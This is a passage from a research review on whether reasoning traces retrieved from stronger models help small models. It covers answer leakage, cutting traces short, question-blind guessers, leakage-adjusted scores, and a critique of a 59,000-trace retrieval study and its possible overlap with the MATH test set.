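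Deleting words can also create new clues. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for scoring written explanations, warns against simply masking the words that reveal an answer. In "Horses do ___ eat meat", for example, the gap almost certainly hides a negation, because English puts "not" after an auxiliary verb. In pilot experiments, models learned to use such clues.

### Why no deletion is enough

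The iodine example is one case of a more general argument:

1. A complete and sound derivation fixes its conclusion. Anyone who accepts the facts and the steps has only one option left.
2. Deleting the sentence that states the conclusion leaves the facts and the steps in place.
3. An own-question trace, when it is good, contains a complete derivation of the answer to the test question.
4. A reader that can follow the steps can therefore recover the answer, and no deletion removes the answer but leaves the reasoning whole.

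It follows that a high score with own-question traces cannot fully separate the benefit of the reasoning from the benefit of the answer.

The same point can be put in terms of information. Seven equally likely options amount to log₂ 7 = 2.8 bits of uncertainty. Rejecting five of them leaves 1 bit, and a complete derivation leaves none, with or without its last line. This assumes a reader of unlimited ability, however. Jiang and colleagues use a measure that counts only what a given family of predictors V can extract. For an answer A and a trace T, the remaining uncertainty is

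H_V(A | T) = min E[−log₂ f(A | T)], taken over all predictors f in V,

where f(A | T) is the probability that the predictor gives to the right answer after reading the trace. A model that cannot halve 800 three times gains nothing from part 2 of the example, while a better one learns the answer from it. Leakage therefore depends on the reader as well as on the text.

Premise 3 is the easiest to dispute, because many traces are not derivations. For example, if a radiation biology question asks which enzyme repairs a certain kind of DNA damage, the writer model may recall the enzyme and add some reasons against the alternatives. But this makes the answer harder to separate from the rest of the trace, since the key fact is almost identical to the answer, with few steps between them. Traces can also be unsound, and an unsound trace may point just as clearly to a wrong option. The trace therefore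 leaks the writer model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Reducing a trace to general facts, such as part 1 of the example, removes most of the leakage. But it also removes the reasoning about the test question, so the experiment then tests only whether facts help. Some leakage may also remain in the choice of facts, because a writer model that has already solved the question will tend to select facts that support its answer. In the example, the law of halving alone made three of the seven options less likely.

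Following an argument is arguably a skill in itself, and a small model that follows a derivation to the right option has done more than copy a letter. But finding "100" at the end of a calculation takes less skill than halving 800 three times, and both earn the same mark. Neither shows that the model could have set up the problem. Small models may still learn something useful from traces written for the question they are answering, but accuracy alone isn't sufficient evidence that they do.

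The most practical proposal is to cut traces off before they reach their conclusion. Whether this works depends on how early in the trace the answer can be recovered.

### How early a trace settles its answer

Researchers usually study this by cutting a model's trace short and forcing the model to answer. They insert the marker that ends the reasoning, add a phrase such as "the final answer is", and record the reply. Repeating this at successive points in the trace shows when the answer stops changing.

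Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. On 58.6% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B, a model of 4 billion parameters, never changed the answer it gave with no reasoning. On 500 mathematics problems, most of them with numeric answers, this happened in only 19.4% of cases. The paper's headline result, that answers change in just 32% of queries, is a poor guide to exam questions because the average includes choosing a software tool, where the answer almost never changed.

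These results overstate how early the text gives the answer away, because the model sees the question throughout and often knows the answer before the trace begins. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this problem by keeping only traces where the model was wrong without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. In these traces, confidence tended to jump at a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of maths problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

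The position of the jump depended mostly on the model. It often came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for a Gemma 4 model, but after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. When they kept only the text up to the jump and changed 20% of its numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole trace and changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, it stayed the same in 95%. The text before the jump largely determined the answer, so cutting the trace early enough to prevent leakage would also remove some of the most important reasoning.

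Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, measured how much reasoning Qwen3.5-9B produces between settling on an answer and stating it. He forced the model to answer after every 2,048 tokens of reasoning and looked for the point from which every forced answer matched the final one. On a hard set of 1,276 problems, 54% of the reasoning came after that point, and on a broader set of 2,275, 64% did. Half of all traces reached that point within the first 36% of their length.

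Explicit statements such as "the answer is" came much later. Lorup searched for the first such statement after which all later ones agreed with the final answer. Only 30% to 61% of traces, depending on the set and model, contained one before the end, and 5% to 11% of the reasoning came after it. Yet 65% to 86% of the answers forced before that statement already matched the final answer. A filter that deletes everything from that statement onwards would therefore leave text from which the model can usually continue to the same answer.

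It is also unclear where to cut a trace. When Lorup stopped each trace as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, Qwen3.5-9B lost 9.2 percentage points on the hard set, because the model often revised its early answers when allowed to continue. A cut at a fixed length would also remove needed steps from some traces, and would leave the answer recoverable in others.

Models can also settle on an answer late in a trace. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gave various versions of a model partial traces of written-out arithmetic and found that they settled on the correct answer mostly near the end. This is plausible for long calculations, where the result depends on every step. Cutting traces short may therefore hide the answer better in such calculations than in questions that depend on one fact.

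*Reasoning Theater* (2026) comes closer to measuring leakage, because it compares forced answers with a separate model's judgement of whether the reasoning so far indicates an answer. On MMLU, a broad and fairly easy multiple-choice test, forced answers were accurate from the start, but the separate model could not identify the answer until later. Forced answers therefore exaggerate early leakage on easy questions. On harder questions, which a small model is more likely to need help with, both measures rose together, so the answer becomes readable roughly as the writer model works it out.

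Traces sometimes mention the answer near the beginning. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), about 36% of traces mentioned the correct answer in the first fifth of the reasoning when the model had not seen it beforehand. When the model had seen it, the share was 45–49%. Some early mentions may be guesses rather than conclusions, but deleting the last line leaves them all in the trace. Researchers who show the writer model the answer key to get better traces should expect more leakage.

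A model can also settle on a wrong answer early in its reasoning. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined a model's wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about images. On average, the wrong option was already ahead after the first quarter of the reasoning, and it stayed ahead. A shortened version of a mistaken trace may therefore still pass on the mistake.

### The question-blind guesser

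Forced answers show what a model can do with the question and part of a trace. A question-blind guesser tests how much the trace itself gives away. It is a model that sees the trace and the answer options, but not the question, and tries to pick the option the writer model chose.

Its score needs a comparison, because options can contain clues of their own. The correct option may be the longest, or the wrong ones may all be variations on it. A second guesser therefore sees the options alone. If the guesser with the trace picks the writer's answer in a share m of cases, and the one without it in a share m₀, then m − m₀ is the amount of leakage it detects. Suppose that a share f of traces reveals the answer and that the guesser does no better than m₀ on the others. Then m = f + (1 − f)m₀, and so

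f = (m − m₀) / (1 − m₀).

If the seven options contain no clues, m₀ is 1/7. If a guesser then picked the writer's answer 57% of the time, that would imply that half of the traces reveal it.

A low score is reassuring only if the guesser reads at least as well as the reader model. A high score is also ambiguous, because traces often repeat the question. Part 2 of the iodine example contains every number needed to solve the problem, so a strong guesser might reconstruct the question and answer it. The answer is still recoverable, but perhaps only with more work than a weak reader model could manage. Running the test with both the reader model and a stronger model would help show how much work recovering the answer takes.

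### Earlier measures for explanations

The idea of guessing an answer from its explanation alone is older than reasoning models. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model's written explanations help an observer predict its answers. An explanation that simply repeats the answer would score very well on this test, so they trained a language model as the observer and had it predict each answer three times: from the question, from the explanation, and from both.

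An explanation counts as leaking if the observer predicts the answer from the explanation alone. For the leaking group and the non-leaking group separately, Hase and colleagues calculate the observer's accuracy with question and explanation, minus its accuracy with the question only. Their score is the plain average of the two differences:

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁),

where LAS₀ is the difference for non-leaking explanations and LAS₁ the one for leaking explanations. Each group gets half the weight, however many explanations it contains.

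By this test, human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time on a set of common-sense questions and about 97% on a set about whether one sentence follows from another. Hase and colleagues did not conclude that these explanations were bad. A good explanation normally makes its conclusion obvious, which is why leakage is so hard to remove from traces. But *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) points out that frequent leakage can overwhelm the adjustment the average is meant to make, and that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks.

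*REV* (2022) replaced accuracy with a measure of how much information an explanation adds to a baseline sentence that merely combines the question and the answer. Jiang and colleagues objected that this baseline already contains the answer, so little uncertainty remains for the explanation to reduce.

Jiang and colleagues' method, RORA, has a small model predict the answer from the explanation alone and identifies the words that model relies on. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. The evaluating model then trains on all versions at once, which discourages it from using the words that changed. Jiang and colleagues tested RORA on yes-or-no questions by adding a sentence such as "The answer is True" to lists of relevant facts that people had written. The added sentence raised the score from 0.121 to 0.673 without RORA, but only from 0.115 to 0.119 with it.

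RORA can thus tell a restated answer from a useful explanation, but it would mostly leave in a chain of steps that leads to the answer. Jiang and colleagues chose a small model for RORA's first step because it would pick up shortcuts and not reasoning. They also describe the leaking and useful parts of an explanation as "deeply entangled".

Hase and colleagues' grouping is easier to adapt. Researchers could divide own-question traces by whether a guesser that sees the trace but not the question finds the answer, then compare the reader model's gain in each group. A gain only from the leaking traces would suggest that leakage was responsible, but would not prove it, because traces that make their answer obvious may also belong to easier questions.

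### How recent work checks hints

Hints, like answer-stripped traces, should help without giving the answer. Many leakage checks for hints are weak. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) searched mathematics hints for the exact answer and, for most languages, found it in almost none of the helpful ones. In the iodine trace, the same search would find "100" in parts 3 and 6 but miss "an eighth of the original activity".

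*Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) asked a judge model whether a set of hints revealed too much. This can catch paraphrases, but the judge saw the correct answer, and hints can look more revealing to someone who already knows it. *HintEval* (2025), a software toolkit, gives each hint a leakage score. For a study with human raters, its developers generated five hints for each of 500 questions and discarded those that scored above 0.8, which left 2,214 of the 2,500. The raters then judged leakage on a five-point scale.

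Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough recent check for leaked answers in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short hints for larger models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The hints raised scores on the main benchmark by 3.8 to 7.7 percentage points, so the researchers had to rule out that the hints were giving away answers.

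Several small text classifiers were trained to find the correct option without seeing the image or the question. With the options alone, they were right 24.6% to 27.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. With the hint as well, they scored 22.4% to 30.5%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is very nearly the comparison between a question-blind guesser and one that sees only the options. The test could have missed a moderate leak, because two of the three confidence intervals for the most flexible classifier with hints reached above 37%.

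Hou and colleagues also tested stronger, larger models by giving them the question, the options and the hint, but no image. On the main benchmark, the hint raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.5 points, to at most 54.4%, compared with 84% to 91% when the image was included too. The hints apparently revealed a little about the answer, but too little to explain most of the larger models' performance.

This is encouraging for hints but probably doesn't carry over to traces. The hint writer learned from examples that an editing model had screened for leaked answers and unnecessary reasoning, and it wrote only one to three short items. A trace is written to reach an answer, and when Hou and colleagues trained the same small model to write rationales instead of hints, the rationales often stated the answer outright.

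### How much leakage alone could produce

A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let f be the share of traces that reveal the writer model's answer, g the writer's accuracy, and b the reader's accuracy without help. If the reader always adopts a revealed answer and gets nothing from the other traces, its expected accuracy is

accuracy = f × g + (1 − f) × b.

Take f = 0.69 and g = 0.95, both of which are assumptions. With TinyLlama's unaided score of 0.176 on the generated questions, the formula gives

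0.69 × 0.95 + 0.31 × 0.176 = 0.710,

which is exactly its score with detailed traces. Leakage alone could therefore have produced the entire gain. The match is no evidence that it did, because the value of f was chosen to fit. Other pairs fit equally well, such as f = 0.79 with g = 0.85. The study reports neither number.

The formula simplifies to a gain of f × (g − b), so a revealed answer helps only to the extent that the writer is better than the reader. The rationales in the study by Hou and colleagues often stated an answer but had little effect, possibly because a small model wrote them and larger models read them. Two of the larger models gained 1.4 and 2.5 points, and the third lost 1.9.

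The formula also roughly fits the whole Argonne study with a single pair of values, f = 0.7 and g = 0.95. It predicts the best trace score on the generated questions to within 2 percentage points for six of the eight reader models and to within about 5 for SmolLM3 and OLMo. But any kind of help that corrects a similar share of each model's errors would produce the same pattern. The formula can also reproduce the scores with chunks, which contain no answer from GPT-4.1. This requires values of f between 0.28 and 0.69 for the six models with longer context windows.

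The assumptions are also rough. A weak reader may overlook a revealed answer, and traces that don't reveal one may still help. If answers are easier to spot on easy questions, the remaining questions are harder than average, so b is too high for them.

The formula gives a prediction that someone could test without running the reader models on the questions again. If leakage alone explains TinyLlama's gain and GPT-4.1's accuracy is 95%, a guesser that reads as well as TinyLlama but doesn't see the question should pick GPT-4.1's answer for about 73% of the detailed traces. This total includes the 69% that reveal the answer and one in seven of the rest, which it would guess by chance. A score near the 14.3% expected by chance would be strong evidence against leakage as the explanation.

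## Traces written for other problems

A trace written for another problem cannot reveal the answer to the test question unless the collection contains that question in some form, so the reader model still has to work the answer out. These traces are therefore the cleaner test of whether a stronger model's reasoning is worth retrieving.

Such a trace can still be useful. Suppose the test question is the earlier iodine-131 question, and the index returns a trace about phosphorus-32, whose half-life is about 14 days. In that trace, 600 MBq fall to 150 MBq after 28 days. The reader model can reuse the method of counting the half-lives and halving the activity that many times. It may also pick up a related fact, such as that activity falls faster than decay alone predicts if the body excretes the isotope. The trace may also include a warning against the common error of dividing by the number of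 half-lives. None of this reveals the answer, 100 MBq. But a weak reader model may copy the trace's numbers, as perhaps happened on the mathematical questions of the ASTRO exam.

### A collection of 59,000 traces

Arabzadeh and colleagues did the main study of such traces in May 2026. They took 59,000 problems, about 90% of them mathematical, from the collection Muennighoff and colleagues assembled for their model s1. Each problem came with a trace by Gemini-2-thinking, a Google reasoning model. For every test question, Arabzadeh's team retrieved the three nearest texts and prompted the reader model to use hints and strategies from them.

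The raw traces average 1,641 words. Arabzadeh and colleagues tested them whole and in chunks of 512 tokens. They also had a smaller model, Gemini-2-Flash-Lite, rewrite every trace in three ways, which cost about $65 for the whole collection. One of their examples starts from a problem that asks how many coins someone flips if the probability that at most one shows tails is 3/16.

| Rewriting | Average length (words) | Content for the coin problem |
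|---|---|---|
| Steps | 239 | Write the probability as (1 + n)/2ⁿ and set it equal to 3/16. Try whole numbers until n = 5 fits. The expression keeps falling as n grows, so there is no other solution. |
| Core idea | 261 | Three summaries, each more abstract than the last. The final one is to turn the condition into 1 + n = 3 · 2ⁿ⁻⁴ and search the whole numbers. |
| Likely mistakes | 454 | Assuming without proof that there is only one solution, mishandling logarithms, or forgetting the factor n in the probability of exactly one tail. Check the result in the original equation. |

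The prompts for all three rewritings ask for the problem at the top and its final answer at the end.

### Large reader models

The main experiment tested GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B (an open model from OpenAI) and Gemini-2.5-Flash as reader models. The test questions were 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME (an American mathematics competition), the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, and 202 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The table gives the percentage correct.

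| Test and reader model | No help | Whole traces | Trace chunks | Steps | Core idea | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME: GPT-5 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 88.3 | 93.3 |
| AIME: GPT-OSS-120B | 78.3 | 73.3 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 83.3 | 81.7 |
| AIME: Gemini-2.5-Flash | 53.3 | 73.3 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 76.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond: GPT-5 | 83.8 | 80.8 | 84.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 84.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond: GPT-OSS-120B | 70.7 | 69.2 | 71.7 | 70.7 | 74.7 | 71.7 |
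| GPQA-Diamond: Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.3 | 76.3 | 79.3 | 80.8 | 78.8 | 79.3 |
| LiveCodeBench: GPT-5 | 57.4 | 57.9 | 60.9 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 59.9 |
| LiveCodeBench: GPT-OSS-120B | 57.9 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 61.4 | 60.9 | 58.4 |
| LiveCodeBench: Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.1 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |

The models did better with trace chunks than with no help in all nine rows, but apart from Gemini-2.5-Flash on AIME, the gains were only 1 to 7 points. Rewritten steps won three comparisons against chunks, tied one and lost five, so for these reader models, cutting traces into pieces helped about as much as rewriting them. Arabzadeh and colleagues write that rewritten traces consistently outperform raw ones, but this is roughly true only when the raw traces are left whole.

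Arabzadeh and colleagues say that they averaged eight replies per problem on AIME, but every reported AIME score equals a whole number of problems out of 60 (86.7% is 52, 91.7% is 55 and 93.3% is 56). An average of eight replies per problem would move in steps of 1/480, or about 0.2 points, and only about one in eight such averages would equal a whole number of problems. The GPQA-Diamond scores, which they describe as averages of four replies, follow the same pattern with 198 questions. Each problem seems to have contributed one result, perhaps from a single reply or a majority vote. The released code should show which.

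One AIME problem is worth 1.7 points, so GPT-5's best gain, from 86.7% to 93.3%, is four problems. Even if GPT-5 gained those four and lost none, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided one time in eight. Switching to a different embedding model raised GPT-OSS-120B's score with rewritten steps from 81.7% to 88.3%, also by four problems. Gemini-2.5-Flash's gain of 16 problems with trace chunks is far too large to be due to chance.

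Part of the gain may come from the model finishing more replies within the token limit rather than from better reasoning. Arabzadeh and colleagues describe one AIME problem on which all eight unaided replies from Gemini-2.5-Flash broke off mid-sentence before reaching an answer, probably because they hit the limit of about 16,000 tokens. With the "likely mistakes" rewriting, seven of eight replies were correct. Counting the unfinished replies in each condition would show how often this happened and how much of the gain it explains.

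### What the comparisons rule out

Arabzadeh and colleagues included random passages from web collections to check whether any added text would help. This is a weak control, because a random web page looks nothing like a worked problem. Random traces from the same collection as the retrieved ones would be better, because they would match the retrieved traces in style and layout and differ only in their relevance to the question.

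The comparison with relevant web text is more informative. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 80.0% on AIME with trace chunks, but at most 60.0% with passages from Wikipedia, arXiv, GitHub and other general collections, one of which has more than 639 million documents. Finding text on the right topic therefore doesn't account for the score with trace chunks. The comparison rules out much less for GPT-5, which scored 91.7% with passages from GitHub and the same with trace chunks.

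To test whether a related problem and its solution are enough without the thinking behind them, Arabzadeh and colleagues retrieved only the final outputs, which in a reasoning model usually contain a short written solution. The thinking seems to help in mathematics. On AIME, all three readers scored lower with outputs than with trace chunks: 81.7% against 91.7% for GPT-5, 83.3% against 85.0% for GPT-OSS-120B, and 68.3% against 80.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. On LiveCodeBench, however, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored higher with outputs (56.4%) than with traces (48.0%), possibly because a finished program is easier to adapt than the thinking behind it.

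They also had three writer models solve the same 59,000 problems, so any difference must come from what the writers wrote. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 80.0% on AIME with traces by Gemini-2-thinking, 68.3% with traces by QwQ-32B, and 45.0% with traces by GPT-OSS-120B, below its unaided score. GPT-OSS-120B solves far more AIME problems unaided than Gemini-2.5-Flash does, so a strong solver isn't necessarily a useful writer. With GPT-OSS-120B's traces, GPT-5 fell from 83.8% to 52.0% on GPQA-Diamond. Such a large drop in such a capable model suggests something went wrong with the form of the replies.

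Traces can lower a model's score even after rewriting. Gemini-2.5-Flash fell from 77.3% to 58.1% on GPQA-Diamond when it was given "core idea" rewrites of traces from a second collection, which has 114,000 problems with traces by QwQ-32B.

### Small reader models on MATH

AIME is too hard for most small models, so Arabzadeh and colleagues tested four weaker models on MATH, a collection of competition problems published by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2021. One of the four, Qwen2.5-32B, is too large to count as small in this report.

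| Reader model | Parameters (billions) | No help | Raw trace chunks | Rewritten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 53.5 |
| OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | 8 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 72.2 |
| Mathstral-7B | 7 | 47.5 | 45.0 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 | 73.6 | 74.7 | 80.4 |

Raw chunks made little difference and lowered the scores of the two models specialised in mathematics. Rewritten steps raised every score by 6.8 to 13.6 points compared with no help. This is the best evidence so far that traces written for other questions help small models, and it suggests that the traces must be rewritten to do so.

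The obvious explanation is that small models can follow seven clean steps more easily than a long, meandering trace. The answer format may also contribute. The rewritten steps end with the answer in a box, the usual layout for answers to MATH problems, while most raw chunks come from the middle of a trace and would not show this. If the small model copies the layout, a program can find its answer more easily, and earlier experiments on worked examples showed how much that can matter. Arabzadeh and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to clean up answers that simple rules could not parse, which should reduce this effect but may not remove it.

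Only the large readers have scores for the controls (web passages, final outputs and other writers), so a change of layout could still explain the small readers' results. Randomly chosen rewritten traces would be an easy way to test this, because they have the same layout but aren't relevant to the problem.

### When the collection contains the test question

Corpus overlap could also explain the results on MATH. Arabzadeh and colleagues rely on two safeguards against it.

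The first safeguard is the release date. The AIME 2025–2026 problems appeared after the source collections, which is a good safeguard against exact copies, though an older problem may still use the same idea. This doesn't work for MATH, which was already public in 2021. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (Wu, Sachan and colleagues, 2026) used dates in a similar way when comparing its own system with live web search. It excluded pages from after 2023 because many search results directly contained the answers to its test questions.

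The second safeguard is a filter for shared wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens; for simplicity, the examples here count words. If A is the set of 13-grams in a test question and B the set in an entry of the collection, their Jaccard overlap is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of 13-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either. Arabzadeh and colleagues removed every entry whose overlap with a test question exceeded 0.05, about 1.8% of the data. This catches copied text but not reworded problems, as an invented pair shows:

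> Test question: A bag holds 5 red and 7 blue marbles. Ana draws two marbles at random without replacement. What is the probability that both are red?
>
> In the collection: An urn contains seven blue balls and five red ones. Someone takes out two balls, one after the other, without putting the first back. How likely is it that both balls are red?

Both answers are 5/33, but the two texts never share more than two words in a row, so their overlap is zero for 13-grams and would be zero even for 3-grams. An embedding network would place the two texts close together, but it would do the same with any two problems about drawing marbles. Arabzadeh and colleagues found high embedding similarity between test questions and retrieved traces, which they rightly treat as a normal result of retrieval. Finding a reworded copy therefore requires reading the closest pairs.

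The filter may even miss exact copies if it compares the question with the whole trace. A 60-word question contains 48 runs of 13 words, and an average raw trace of 1,641 words contains 1,629. If the trace quoted the whole question, the overlap would be 48/1,629, or 0.03, which is below the threshold. Comparing the question with only the other problem's statement would avoid this. Arabzadeh and colleagues don't specify which text the filter used, though their published check compares test questions with retrieved traces.

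Near-copies of test problems can raise scores even when their numbers differ. *Retrieval-of-Thought* (Ahmed, Khan and colleagues, 2025) used a collection built entirely from altered versions of its test problems, with the same structure and different constants. The retrieved hints described operations in general terms, without specific numbers, but still raised Qwen3-0.6B from 24.2% to 31.8%, Qwen3-1.7B from 59.1% to 66.7% and Qwen3-8B from 77.3% to 89.4%. Qwen3-4B fell from 86.4% to 83.3%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 66 problems, so each change would be two to eight problems. But the increases are larger than any the same models got from an ordinary collection.

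There is a real risk that the s1 collection overlaps with the MATH problems used for testing. Arabzadeh and colleagues do not list the sources of the s1 problems, but the collection draws on existing public problem sets and very likely includes MATH, which is widely reused. They do not say which part of MATH they tested on, and their reported overlap checks cover only AIME, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench. The filter removed roughly 1,000 of the 59,000 entries. The standard MATH test set has 5,000 problems, so if the collection contained most of them, the filter left many of them in.

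Rewritten traces keep their own answers. The answer to another problem is usually useless to the reader or mildly distracting, but if that problem is the test question in different words, the reader receives the problem, the solution and the boxed answer together in about 240 words. A raw trace is long enough to fill several chunks, and the chunk nearest to the question may be the one that restates the problem, well before the answer. Overlap between the traced problems and the test questions would therefore produce the same pattern as the results on MATH, where small readers benefited greatly from rewritten steps but little from raw chunks.

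A fairly small overlap in questions could account for the gains. If the retrieved answers are always correct, the earlier leakage formula gives the gain as the share of overlapping questions times the reader's unaided error rate. For Mathstral-7B, with a gain of 13.6 points and an unaided error rate of 52.5%, an overlap of 26% would be enough. The figure is 25% for OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, 26% for Qwen2.5-32B and 14% for Llama-3.1-8B.

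Complete overlap is unlikely, because a model given the question and its answer in the prompt should score far above 53.5% or 61.1%. Partial overlap is possible. Anyone with the collection could check by searching it for the MATH test problems, removing every match and close variant, and rerunning the four readers.

### Retrieving smaller pieces of reasoning

Other researchers have broken traces or solutions into smaller units and retrieved those. Their results for small models range from large gains to slight losses.

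The largest gains on questions that depend on facts come from *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran, 2025). The researchers put similar training questions into groups of about three and had GPT-5 write one instruction of about 280 words for each group. Each instruction contains background facts, a procedure and a list of common mistakes. The reader model receives the five instructions whose training questions are closest to the test question. The 2026 revision of the paper tests five readers of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters on medical exam questions (MedQA), professional law (MMLU Law) and mathematical word problems (MathQA). The table gives their average scores.

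| Condition | MedQA | MMLU Law | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 64.3 | 50.9 | 84.1 |
| Five fixed worked examples by GPT-5 | 62.6 | 50.0 | 83.9 |
| Five random instructions | 62.3 | 48.9 | 83.4 |
| Five textbook passages | 68.1 | – | – |
| Five retrieved instructions | 74.9 | 54.2 | 86.5 |
| Majority vote over three replies, no retrieval | 66.6 | 51.8 | 87.4 |

Random instructions, the control missing from the study by Arabzadeh and colleagues, lowered the average score on all three tests. They had the same author, style and layout as the retrieved instructions, so the gain from retrieval must come from what the retrieved instructions contain. On MedQA, the gain was largest for the weakest reader, Qwen 3.5 2B, which rose from 51.8% to 67.6%, while Qwen 3.5 4B rose from 78.7% to 84.0%. In mathematics, retrieval did slightly worse than asking the model three times and taking the majority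 answer.

Alkiek and colleagues also separately tested the three parts of an instruction (background facts, a procedure and a list of common mistakes) on questions that the readers had got wrong. On MedQA, the facts alone corrected almost as many answers as the full instruction, and the procedure alone about half as many. On law questions that a reader got right only occasionally, the list of common mistakes helped more than the facts.

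Their checks for overlap and leakage are unusually thorough. No test question shared a 13-gram with any instruction. At most 0.4% of the questions in any test shared an 8-gram, and when the researchers read these matches, they found only stock phrases. They also had the reader models guess answers without seeing the questions. On MedQA, the readers picked the correct option 38.4% of the time with the retrieved instructions and 22.7% with the options alone. Textbook passages produced 39.8%, so the increase with instructions does not by itself indicate leakage. Any text retrieved using the question can reveal something about it, so the guessing score needs to be compared with the score from other retrieved text as well as from the options alone.

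A reworded test question could still be among the training questions, because both sets come from the same exams. But the instructions summarise several questions and do not pair a particular question with its answer, so overlap would probably matter less here than with rewritten traces.

Ahmed and colleagues split 3,340 solution templates into single steps and linked each step to the one that follows it and to similar steps in other templates. For a new problem, their program picks a starting step and follows the links, each time choosing a step that resembles the problem or continues the same template. It stops after at most eight steps and gives the chosen steps to the reader as a plan.

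The aim was mainly to shorten replies, and accuracy mostly fell slightly. The percentages for the four sets of competition problems fit a total of 112 problems, which implies the following counts. With the plan in the prompt, the number solved fell from 23 to 21 for Qwen3-0.6B, from 57 to 53 for the 1.7B version, from 78 to 76 for the 4B version, and from 89 to 84 for the 14B version, but rose from 77 to 79 for the 8B version. Placing the plan inside the model's own reasoning saved more tokens, but Qwen3-0.6B then solved only 7 problems. Much of that saving may come from the model giving up early.

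The paper's text reports a score of about 44% for Qwen3-1.7B with the plan inside its reasoning, but the four scores in the paper's table average 32%. Results were better for two readers from other model families. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, rose from 77.5% to 87.5% on one set of 40 problems and from 40.7% to 51.9% on another of 27 problems.

Wu and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, using QwQ-32B to break about 3 million DeepSeek-R1 traces into 32 million pairs, each a small general question and a procedure for answering it. One pair, for example, covers how to convert a number from base b to base 10. When the reader model begins to reason, the program has it write a search query, retrieves three procedures, and generates a separate group of replies with each. Of the eight replies produced, it keeps four, preferring short ones because long replies tend to be uncertain.

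Choosing short replies can raise scores by itself, so they applied the same selection without retrieval. The table gives unweighted averages over their six tests in mathematics, science and programming.

| Reader model | No help | Openings of three traces | Summary of one trace | Short replies, no retrieval | Short replies, retrieved procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.3 | 36.2 | 38.1 | 43.5 | 45.5 |
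| OpenThinker3-7B | 45.4 | 42.4 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.4 | 54.6 | 53.9 | 63.8 | 69.3 |

For the two small readers, about half of the total gain comes from preferring short replies. Retrieval adds about 2 points for one and 7 for the other. In runs with 30 replies per problem, OpenThinker3-7B scored 75.8% on AIME 2024 when it received procedures but 54.7% when it wrote a query and received nothing back, so phrasing a search query does not explain the rest of the gain. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their traces cover the same subjects as the tests, that earlier filtering does not remove every risk of overlap, and that they did not measure which entries produce the gains.

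### Conflicting results for raw and summarised traces

Raw traces have no consistent effect. Arabzadeh and colleagues found that chunks of traces helped every large reader on every test but had mixed effects on weaker readers. Wu and colleagues retrieved the first 256 tokens of three traces, and scores fell in all 18 combinations of reader and test. One of those readers was Qwen3-32B, so reader size doesn't fully explain the different results. The choice of passage may explain them. Arabzadeh and colleagues retrieved the part of a trace that best matched the question, while Wu and colleagues always used the opening, hoping it contained a plan.

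Work on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, also favours rewriting traces. *Federation over Text* (Yao, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is not a small model, on tasks unlike those that produced the traces. Retrieving raw traces lowered the agents' score from 56.5 to 45.8, while a short library of lessons distilled from traces raised it to 74.7.

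The results for summarised traces are harder to reconcile. Wu and colleagues had QwQ-32B turn the nearest trace into a short general procedure, similar to the rewritten steps of Arabzadeh and colleagues. This changed the scores of their three reader models by +1.6, +1.4 and −1.0 points on a 500-problem subset of MATH, whereas the rewritten steps raised scores on MATH by 6.8 to 13.6 points.

The readers Wu and colleagues tested are reasoning models that already solved 81% to 91% of the subset, so they had less to gain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was also trained on traces by DeepSeek-R1, the model that wrote the traces in the collection, so a summary may add little to what it has already learned. Llama-3.1-8B, the model it derives from, had no such training and gained 7.6 points from rewritten steps. Overlap between MATH and the s1 problems could explain the difference equally well. Testing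 both Llama models with both collections, after removing every MATH problem and its variants, would help decide between the two explanations.

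## Whether the small model reasons from the trace or follows it

A small model that answers correctly after reading a trace may have worked through the steps or just picked the option the trace points to. Its score is the same either way. But a model that only follows the trace will also repeat any mistakes in it, and will gain little from a trace that stops early or concerns another problem.

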